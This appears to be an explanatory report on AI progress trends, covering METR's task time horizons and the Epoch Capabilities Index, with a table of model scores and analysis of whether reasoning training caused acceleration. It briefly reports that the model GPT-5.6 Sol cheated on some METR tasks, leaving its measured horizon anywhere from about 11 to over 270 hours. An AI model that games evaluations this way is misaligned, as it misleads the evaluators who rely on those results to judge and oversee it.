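METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR published new results on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

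The slope changed most on this measure, but some of the early speedup may come from the measure itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easy range in 2024, when the trend became steeper.

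But this can't explain how the best models then went from 30-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks, more than six doublings, in about two years. Above 30 minutes, in the range Fithian studied, a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human.

The measurements have become less certain as models have improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and that METR estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In June it could not give a firm figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer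 tasks but acknowledged that measurement is getting harder.

The trend does not show how much of the progress came from the new method and how much from the compute spent on it. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. Ord makes a similar argument about cost. The November results show no slowdown yet.

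The gains are also uneven. METR's latest tests included work that requires judgment, where a program can't easily check the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this if reinforcement learning with checkable answers caused much of the speedup. A general increase in compute would more naturally have improved both checkable work and work that requires judgment.

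### Epoch's capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Like an Elo rating, it has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of the models tested on it.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
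| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes | 174 |

The best score jumped when reasoning models arrived and has risen faster since. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain that would have taken 1.1 years at 6 points a year. It came out only three months later, so the jump was equal to a little under a year of progress at the older rate.

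The faster slope has mattered more. If the best score had kept rising by 6 points a year from June 2024, it would have reached 174 in late 2031, so Claude Fable 5.2 is about five years ahead of the old trend. That lead built up over more than two years, and no single model accounts for most of it.

The timing does not perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, five months before o1-mini. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates before and after that date at about 8 and 15 points a year. With the higher starting rate, Fable 5.2's lead over the old trend shrinks to about three years. The date could easily be off by a few months because few leading models came out each year, but other changes may have started the acceleration.

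Faster growth in the world's supply of computing probably did not cause progress to speed up, because that growth slowed over the same period. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. But developers moved a much larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning and into answering questions.

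Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made by giving V3's base model reasoning training, scored 139.7 less than a month later. The 6.6-point difference is about the same as o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek said the extra training cost about $294,000, roughly 5% of what it had reported for V3, so a large increase in training compute can't explain the gain.

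R1 uses more compute per answer than the original V3, but some of its gain seems to have come from the training and not from longer answers. In March 2025, DeepSeek released a new version of V3, trained with some of R1's reinforcement learning techniques, that answered without long reasoning. It scored 137.1, 60% of the way from the original V3 to R1. The scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the exact percentage means little.

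It is unclear how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI's report of April 2026 compared four measures and found an acceleration in three: the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. A one-time jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast, fitted these three best, but several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. In the fourth measure, WeirdML, models write machine learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools. Its results fitted a single straight line, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

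Since then, progress on the index may have sped up again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which puts it roughly five months ahead. METR found that progress on Anthropic's own index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of this, but has no decisive evidence. If METR is right, faster progress can now be explained without a new learning method.

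All of these slopes depend on the units. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does. A rise from 130 to 140 might be a larger or smaller improvement than one from 160 to 170, and stretching one end of the scale could turn a straight line into an accelerating curve.

Comparing only the order of the scores avoids this problem. GPT-4.5 was the first leading model without reasoning to score higher than o1-mini, and it came five and a half months later. By that measure, the first reasoning models were about half a year ahead of models without reasoning.
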